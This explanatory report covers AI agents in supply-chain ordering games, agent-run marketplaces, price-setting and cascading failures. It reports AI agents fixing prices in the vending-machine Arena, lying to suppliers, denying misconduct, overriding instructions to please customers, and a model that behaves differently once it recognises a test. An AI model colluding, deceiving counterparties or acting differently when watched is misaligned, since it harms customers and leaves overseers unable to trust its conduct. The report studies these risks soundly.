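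Sharing data had mixed results. When a central program gave every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by between 7 and 38 per cent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini a great deal, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Sharing information about stock and goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

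Further training produced the largest improvement. The model played many simulated games, and the training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in the same week of parallel games. One model learned from all four positions, and a separate copy then ran each company using only local information.

| Qwen-3 4B agents, 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Costliest of 30 runs |
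|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Pooled training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues' results don't show that a chain-wide reward caused this success, as they claim. They tried four ways of scoring decisions, including by the whole chain's cost. The version that worked best, which produced the figures in the table, scored each decision by that company's own later costs. When they trained four separate models, each on its own company's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The two methods therefore differ more in whether the companies pooled their experience than in what each agent was rewarded for. Independent companies would find such pooling difficult too, because it means training a common model on everyone's costs.

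### Orders in bursts

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapts a different classroom game, with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. A company that runs out of stock loses the sale instead of owing the goods, and no company can order on credit. Orders normally take three periods to arrive. An agent's score is its own company's final cash plus the value of its stock, provided it fills at least 90 per cent of its customer's orders. Customers want about 12 units a period. In half the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods.

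Three small models each played six 12-period games. Two scripted rules played the same games, one that passes on every order unchanged and one that uses a textbook formula to keep stock at a target. The table gives the average bullwhip ratio for each model and rule.

| Who places the orders | Retailer | Supplier | Retailer, with fire | Supplier, with fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
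| Textbook formula | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

The textbook formula also amplifies demand a great deal, so the language models aren't responsible for all of the effect. The models added batching, with DeepSeek and Luna ordering nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. A real buyer might do this to save on delivery charges, but the game has no fixed cost per order. Customers were little affected, because every model filled at least 94 per cent of their orders in every game. But the chain as a whole scored lower than it did under the scripted rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

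The agents could also post public messages, which they used mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Amar searched the messages by keyword and found no proposals for side deals involving money, though the search might have missed some. Agents in other simulations have colluded, and this result is only weak evidence that these agents wouldn't. The rules banned side deals, the agents were told that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to transfer money.

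The exact ratios are unreliable, because they changed greatly when Amar reran Luna's games with the fire, using the same demand and settings. The supplier's ratio in one game went from 8.0 to 134.2, and the factory's in another went from 6.9 to 113.4. The fire seemed to make almost no difference to Luna's factory in the first set of runs, but seemed to multiply the factory's ratio by about six in the second. Amar also found that when a model failed to answer, for instance because it had used up its word limit on hidden reasoning, the software recorded an order of zero. Such failures affected 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions at first and 7 after repairs. Two results still held at every company after the reruns. DeepSeek and Luna both amplified demand more than the pass-through rule, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook formula. GLM played only once, so its results were not tested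 by a rerun.

### Typhoon warnings

The models in those experiments were small or fairly old. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four recent models in a Beer Game where the third company is an importer that receives its goods through a port. The researchers told every agent how customer demand varied and asked it to minimise the whole chain's cost.

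On day 11, a warning gives a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon will close the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. A closure would start on day 17 and last three days. Orders take four days to arrive, so after the warning, the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that would arrive before a closure.

Demand averages 4 units a day, so the importer loses about 12 units in a three-day closure, and a 50 per cent chance of one means an expected loss of 6. In simulations of a standard stock formula, the best response was for only the importer to add half the expected loss to its stock target. If the importer added all of it, the warning brought almost no benefit. If all four companies did the same, the warning raised the chain's cost by 62.8, because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock before the port closed. This is close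 to accidental steering, since a precaution that is nearly harmless at one company becomes expensive when every company takes it.

Three of the four models ordered far too much. The table shows how many extra units each chain ordered when the update pointed towards the port, and the average effect of having a warning system. For comparison, a chain run by the formula cost about 593 in normal weather.

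| Chain | Share of goods on order that agents took into account | Extra units ordered | Effect of warnings on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, importer adds full expected loss | 100% | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 33.1 | +169.4 |

With only ten demand patterns, the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with warnings on all ten. On average, the warning didn't help any model's chain, even when the port did close. Sonnet's importer ordered about two more units a day during the closure, although those goods couldn't arrive until the port reopened. Sonnet's agents also took less account of goods on order than the people in Sterman's experiment, who counted about 34 per cent of them.

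In normal weather, all four models had bullwhip ratios below 1 at every company, unlike the models in the other experiments. But Sonnet's chain still cost 77 per cent more than the formula's in these conditions, mainly because it held too much stock. The bullwhip ratio is itself a proxy, and a chain can score well on it by correcting its mistakes very slowly.

### Objective, planning or information

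Agents might order badly because each minimises its own company's costs at the expense of the other companies. They might also plan badly, whatever their objective, or lack the information they need to plan well. A larger order looks the same whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different remedy.

The clearest sign of conflicting objectives comes from *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which replaced one agent in a supply chain with a more capable model. When the upgraded agent ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that company's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose, which looks like a failure to cooperate.

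However, a chain-wide objective doesn't solve the problem. Croson and Donohue's students had a financial stake in the whole chain's costs and still produced the bullwhip effect, and Joo and colleagues found costly over-ordering by agents that were supposed to minimise the chain's costs. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports 240 Beer Game runs in which agents were told to keep their own costs down, reduce the bullwhip effect and fill at least 95 per cent of orders. The retailers filled 29 per cent on average. The objective can't explain a result that poor, though some shortfall was likely because a retailer began with 16 cases and faced demand for 32 before anything it ordered could arrive.

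Missing information also matters, but agents don't always use the information they have. Jiang and colleagues let agents see stock and backlogs throughout the chain, and costs fell with every model they tried. With four GPT-5 agents, the average cost fell from 567 to 412. However, those agents were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", so the experiment changed both their objective and their information. They still undercounted goods on order. The agents in MANGO Arena volunteered information about their stock but still amplified demand.

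Poor planning is the best-supported explanation. Long and colleagues' pooled training cut costs by 40 per cent, although each agent saw only local information and was rewarded based on its own company's costs. The savings therefore can't have come from a more cooperative goal or more data during the game. Training may also have taught the agents what to expect from one another, an advantage separate companies couldn't count on. The typhoon results also support this explanation, because the agents knew the odds and the timetable but still ordered goods that would arrive too late.

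The wording of an objective can also affect planning. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same goal. Costs fell by 44 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Among advanced models, the effect ranged from a 15 per cent fall for Llama 4 Maverick to a 70 per cent rise for the best Qwen model, although the researchers call it negligible.

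Among these experiments, only Long and colleagues' comparison of training rewards changed whose costs counted while keeping the model and its information the same. Scoring decisions by each company's own later costs worked best, so the comparison provides no evidence that separate objectives were the main problem. But the researchers note that this method also gave the most detailed feedback, which makes it hard to tell how much harm conflicting objectives do. That harm could grow as planning improves, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes may be better at shifting costs onto neighbouring companies.

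### From simulated chains to real companies

All these results come from games with one product and one supplier at each step. Real companies can switch suppliers, cancel orders or call to ask why an order has tripled. They can also require a person to approve anything unusual, which would catch an order for 85 cases from a company that normally wants 4. But real chains also have many products, longer delays and suppliers that serve several competing customers, so companies may compete for scarce goods in ways these games can't show.

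The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Amar set reasoning effort to low, as did Joo and colleagues, and nobody tested the strongest models of late 2026 at higher reasoning effort. In most of the experiments, every company used the same model. A real chain would probably combine different models, people and older software, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the mixture matters.

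A company can also set order quantities without a language model. In the typhoon study, ordering with any of the four models in normal weather cost between 4 and 77 per cent more than ordering with a simple stock formula. An agent could read the warnings and negotiate with suppliers while a formula sets the order size, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

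## Bargaining and price-fixing between AI agents

In the supply-chain games, the agents could not change prices and decided only how much to order. When agents also negotiate and set prices, a company's agent may get a poor deal without anyone at the company noticing. It may also get a good deal by cooperating with competitors at the customers' expense.

### An office market run by agents

In December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

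The researchers ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants exchanged goods for only one of the runs, an all-Opus run in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They answered a survey about all four runs before learning which one counted.

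| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

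The stronger model's advantage was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05, whether it was buying or selling. In one case, a broken folding bike fetched $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. But the agents chose their own trading partners, so if Opus also found keener buyers, the estimates overstate its skill at haggling.

A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the average payoff that Sourbut and colleagues use would not show the loss from having a weaker agent.

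### Satisfied principals

A principal can't tell from a completed deal what a better agent would have obtained. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, the owner has reason to be pleased with any price above that. A sale at $38 gains the owner $8, but an owner represented by Haiku never sees the $65 offer that would have gained $35.

Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so some participants may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

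Anthropic could measure the price gap because it ran the same market several times, but a company normally sees each deal once. If the company judges its agent only by whether the purchasing department is happy, it could overpay for years without finding out.

Agents can also misunderstand what their principals want. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent apparently lacked the information that he already had one.

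The other party's satisfaction is an even worse guide to how well an agent is bargaining. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses, and in 2025 it had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes agents that gave discounts against their instructions to please customers. At one customer's request, an agent began to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and then pursued those scores far more than profit. The customer had in effect replaced the agent's proxy objective with another. The agent sold a different customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, and rated him 10 out of 10 on both scores.

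### Tough instructions and early offers

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to open with low bids and bargain hard. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average. After the researchers controlled for asking price, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but this difference was also not significant.

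The margin of error around those 56 cents is roughly $4 in either direction, so hard bargaining might have saved buyers as much as the stronger model did. The results suggest that a seller who wants a higher price should give the agent a higher figure rather than tell it to bargain more aggressively. That is also uncertain, because sellers who asked for more may have had better goods.

Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed. The results may differ because Claude's interviews turned everyone's wishes into instructions of similar quality, which would have hidden differences in prompt-writing skill. Anthropic's analysis also classified instructions only as aggressive or not aggressive, though prompts can differ in many other ways. A company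 that writes its own instructions may therefore gain more from good wording than Anthropic's employees did.

An agent can also lose money by agreeing too soon. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services and deal with businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. The models came close to the best possible results when the search gave them suitable businesses to choose from, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

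Suppose suppliers' quotes for the same goods are equally likely to fall anywhere between £80 and £120. The first quote averages £100, the lowest of three averages £90, and the lowest of ten averages about £84. An agent that accepts the first quote therefore pays almost 20 per cent more on average than one that waits for ten and takes the lowest, but both can report that they bought the goods within budget. Suppliers that notice an agent accepts the first quote will also have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

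### How pricing programs keep prices high

Competition between sellers normally protects buyers who bargain badly. That protection weakens if the sellers' software learns not to compete. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects that cutting its own price would lead to lower prices later.

The two price-setting companies from the discussion of deliberately distorted objectives illustrate the incentive. With the same costs and demand as before, each charges £52 if both compete.

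| First company's price | Second company's price | First company earns | Second company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| £52 | £52 | £484 | £484 |
| £63 | £63 | £545 | £545 |
| £54.75 | £63 | £613 | £408 |

If both companies charge £63, the first can gain £68 in one period by cutting its price to £54.75. But if the cut sends both prices down to £52 for the next two periods, the first company loses about £61 in each, so the cut doesn't pay. Two programs that reliably respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices can therefore keep prices at £63 without any agreement.

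Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Their programs kept a running estimate of how much each price earned after each combination of recent prices. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. With two sellers, the programs typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion, which in the example above would mean earning between £526 and £538 each. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be impractical with real customers.

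The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no public list of users, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred which stations had the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly prices moved. The paper's first version, from 2020, found that profit margins in areas with two competing stations didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Margins at stations without local competitors didn't rise, so better judgement of what drivers would pay doesn't alone explain the increase. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other, but the researchers couldn't inspect the programs to confirm this.

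In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market and quickly settled above the competitive level. One version of the prompt warned the agents not to undermine profitability, while another reminded them that lower prices usually sell more units. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but higher with the first. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war. A manager could easily add a phrase about protecting long-term profit to a prompt without intending to discourage competition.

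### Cartels between vending machines

Agents that can message one another can make explicit agreements instead of colluding tacitly. They can do this in *Vending-Bench Arena*, a simulation by Andon Labs. It extends *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

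Andon Labs has tested a succession of models this way in 2026, and their conduct has varied greatly.

| Month of report | Main models in the Arena | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and competitors | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 always declined |
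| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the February cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

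Agreements in the July games often broke down. TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), describes a case in which the agents were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14.

That one-cent cut was very profitable because customers in the Arena nearly always buy from the cheapest machine. Suppose 90 customers a day want a bottle of water. If three machines charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes a daily profit of $19.50. If one charges $2.14 and gets all the customers, it makes $57.60. If the other two then match it, each machine makes $19.20, almost as much as under the agreement. But any of them can then gain by cutting its price to $2.13, and the undercutting can continue until there is little profit left.

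Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to break its price agreement with Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation and matched its new price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5. Management sent every complainant the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

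Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

Opus 5 formed cartels but did not win. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The $11,182 often reported for Opus 5 is its average from the single-player test, where it had no competitors to collude with.

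Agents can earn much of the profit in that test without misconduct. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the single-player year. GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September, averaged $15,515.

### Conduct that changes with the model

Opus 4.8 behaved much better than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying about refunds or attempts to control competitors' supplies that had appeared in tests of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. After one agreement, it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and it often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than they had promised.

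Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 could negotiate. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. An agent that refuses only to avoid punishment may collude once it concludes that nobody is checking.

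Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier conduct. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of them concerned coordination, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference. It still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

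The September games were the first in this series without collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and had an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. These balances are higher than July's, but the models were different, so the comparison doesn't show whether cartels help or hurt their members.

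All three models refused to collude with competitors but still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly invented one on purpose. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 understated the prices it had paid by about 21%, telling a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, a supplier refused it a discount, and it told a new supplier that the first one charged the discounted price. The new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

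If a company had updated its Claude agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and kept the same instructions, the agent could have gone from joining cartels in every game to refusing them all. The update from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 might have had the opposite effect. Tests of one version are therefore a poor guide to how the next will behave. Each set of results also comes from only four to six Arena games with different competitors, and an agent's conduct may depend on what the others propose. The rules may matter too, since MANGO Arena banned side deals and its agents apparently proposed none.

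### Training models to win audiences

The Arena tests models as their developers released them. A company might also train a model on its own commercial results, so that whatever wins customers becomes more common in later versions. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience simulated by another language model.

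The models became more persuasive and less truthful, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. In the results that El and Zou highlight, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

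Truthfulness resembles the attributes omitted from the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the training rewarded only the audience's choice. The percentages may not apply to human audiences, who can check claims, complain and remember a seller who misled them. But competition creates pressure to mislead even if no seller wants to, because a company that trains its agent only on accurate pitches could lose customers to one that doesn't.

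### When price-fixing is a proxy failure

Deceptive marketing may eventually damage the company that uses it. Price-fixing is harder to classify, because the agent may be giving its company what the company wants.

Suppose a cartel would add £60,000 a year to a company's profit for three years, £180,000 in total, but would lead to £1 million in fines and damages if the authorities discovered it. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is £250,000, which is more than the cartel would earn. An agent that considers only its sales account would join anyway. This is an ordinary proxy failure, in which the measure omits a cost to the company.

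With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only £100,000. If the company's only goal is money, the agent serves that goal by joining. Neither control nor cooperation has failed in Sourbut and colleagues' sense, but customers in the two-seller example pay £63 a unit instead of £52 and buy a quarter fewer units.

Most companies would say they want to make money lawfully. For a company that means it, a cartel is a proxy failure however likely it is to be discovered, because the balance the agent maximises doesn't include obeying the law. Other companies may be content not to know how their margins improved, much as Kerr suspected that some organisations quietly welcome the behaviour they reward. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two kinds of company apart, because both might give their agents the same instructions.

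A manager who judges an agent by profit would also have little reason to investigate a cartel, because profits would look good until a regulator or customer objected. Detection may therefore depend on someone who monitors the whole market.

The method of collusion also matters legally. US competition law generally forbids agreements between competitors to fix prices, but not similar prices that each seller chose independently. Emails about a $2.15 floor are clear evidence of an agreement, whereas the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study would leave none. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by forbidding its agent to contact competitors, but its customers could still pay the higher price.

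### Whether a simulated cartel counts

One objection to the Arena results is that the agents were playing a game. Deceiving an opponent is legitimate in poker, and an agent may see deception in a simulated market as legitimate too. Reid and colleagues also caution that words like "colluding" describe an agent's behaviour and its effects, and don't imply human-like intent.

The instructions encouraged the agents to put money first. According to the prompt for the single-player test, Andon Labs will judge an agent "solely on your bank account balance". At least when Mythos Preview played, the Arena prompt also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, as quoted in *Andon Labs*, an outside reader's notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for that model.

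Many agents also realised that the market wasn't real. Opus 4.8 reasoned that price coordination was acceptable because the simulation allowed messages between competitors. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because the customers were simulated.

But the objection doesn't explain everything the agents did. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so it hadn't simply concluded that the law didn't apply, yet it later considered proposing a price agreement under the name of "market stabilization". Andon Labs also found that the model refused to commit insurance fraud in the same kind of simulation, even when testers tried to make it. If it had believed that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no more reason to refuse fraud than price-fixing.

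The instructions can't fully explain the price-fixing, since some models fixed prices and others refused. A company might give its agent a similar order to maximise profit, although a careful company would also tell it to obey competition law. Comparing the same model with and without that added instruction would show how much of the misconduct comes from the incomplete objective.

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when a model knows it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, and placed only small orders. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would at work, so Opus 5.5's thirty refusals may be no more representative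 than Opus 5's cartels.

Tests with real money would avoid part of this problem. Project Deal used real goods, but Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and the participants were friendly colleagues, who have less reason to exploit one another than companies do. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The early ventures, including a translation service and a shop for funeral programmes, had each made no more than a few sales, all at a loss. Businesses that sell such different things also have little to gain from fixing prices.

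## Cascading failure and misuse across organisations

A cartel harms customers through the prices they pay. An agent can also cause a cascade, which is a failure that spreads to other companies through their own agents. Those agents act on what the first agent tells them, what it orders from them or how it affects a market they share.

"Cascading misuse" is not an established term, but it suggests a cascade that begins with misuse. Someone misuses an agent when they use its authority for a purpose that its organisation or the law does not permit. A cascade can also begin with a malfunction that nobody intended or exploited, such as a misread price.

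### Three routes between companies

A fault can pass from one organisation to another in a message or an order. Suppose a supplier has 500 cartons of batteries and its agent reports 5,000. A wholesaler's agent relies on that figure and promises 2,000 cartons to a retailer, whose agent advertises a sale for Saturday. Two more companies have made promises they can't keep, although their agents acted sensibly on the information they had. A check with the warehouse would have stopped the error, but agents in the recorded runs described earlier never checked one another's claims unless the rules forced them to. Faults can also grow as they spread, like the agents' erratic orders in the simulated supply chains.

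Agents can also react alike to one signal without passing anything to each other. Suppose 20 importers' agents read a notice about delays at a port, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it as a closure and placing an emergency order. On average, one agent will misread the notice, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, it is practically impossible for all 20 agents to make the mistake. If the agents are copies of one model that read the notice in the same way, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 place emergency orders at once, which a haulier would find much harder to handle than a single order. These are separate failures with a common cause, and they become a cascade when the rush harms someone else.

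The remaining way for a failure to spread is through feedback in a shared market. An agent's trades move a price or a volume, other agents respond, and their responses move it further. The two booksellers' programs did this to the price of a single textbook. In a larger market, the loop can harm companies that have never dealt with the company whose agent started it.

### A simple model of spread

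Suppose each faulty agent deals with four agents that the fault has not yet reached, and passes it to each of them with probability 0.2. On average, it passes the fault to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others. They pass it to 0.64 more, and so on. Including the first agent, the expected total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

| Probability of passing the fault on | Others reached directly, on average | Faults that go no further | Expected total |
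|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 66% | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 41% | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 33% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 32% | no limit |

Raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.24 multiplies the expected total by five. At 0.25 every chain still ends eventually, but a few are so long that the expected total is infinite. Above 0.25 some chains never end, including about 40 per cent of them at 0.30. A company that has seen two or three faults die out therefore knows little about how far the next one will spread.

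The model leaves out much that affects how far a fault spreads. The number of companies is finite, and they often share counterparties, so a real fault would repeatedly return to agents it had already reached and would spread less than the model predicts. But some agents have far more than four counterparties, and a fault in the agent of a large marketplace could reach thousands of companies in one step.

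The probability of passing on a fault may also vary from fault to fault, especially if many companies use the same model. Suppose copies of that model pass on one kind of fault with probability 0.6 and every other kind with probability 0.1. If a fifth of faults are of the first kind, the average probability is still 0.2. But with a fault of the first kind, each faulty agent passes the fault to 2.4 others on average, and the expected total number of faulty agents has no limit.

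Counting agents ignores the size of the loss at each one. If the loss grows by 20 per cent at every step, the expected total loss in the original example is 25 times the first company's loss instead of five times. The model also doesn't allow for people noticing some faults and stopping them, as they would in practice. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and estimating the real one would take data from many companies.

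### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-known example of feedback through a market, the crash of 6 May 2010, predates today's AI agents. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points that day, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, and regained much of the loss before the close (CNNMoney, 2010). Staff of the two responsible US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings on 30 September.

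Regulators traced the start of the flash crash to a mutual fund group that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. At 2.32 pm, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, the group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to TraderPlanet, the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group left the selling to a program. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

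High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said much of the day's volume was "hot potato volume", meaning contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. In remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he pointed out that the market could absorb the order only if there were buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

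The selling program therefore relied on a proxy. Volume usually indicates how much a market can absorb, but the program's own sales were adding to it. A rough model shows how this can run away. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Volume then settles at

10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09*h*).

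| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

At 12 times, 0.09*h* is more than 1, and both figures keep rising until the program has nothing left to sell. The arithmetic is the same as in the spreading model, with trades in place of faulty agents. The program sells nine times as fast in the last row as in the first, even though no new buyer has appeared.

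The trouble then spread from futures to individual shares. TraderPlanet quotes the regulators' finding that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. Many people on the losing side of those trades had presumably never dealt with the fund group.

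The exchange's operator disputed this account, replying that the fund group's orders were legitimate hedging and made up less than 9 per cent of volume while the program was running. The low percentage is a weak defence, because a program that sells a fixed 9 per cent of volume will have a small share of the market however much it sells.

Regulators later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete, to make others believe that selling pressure was growing. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash, but questions whether one manipulator or one ordinary order could have caused it. It compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them.

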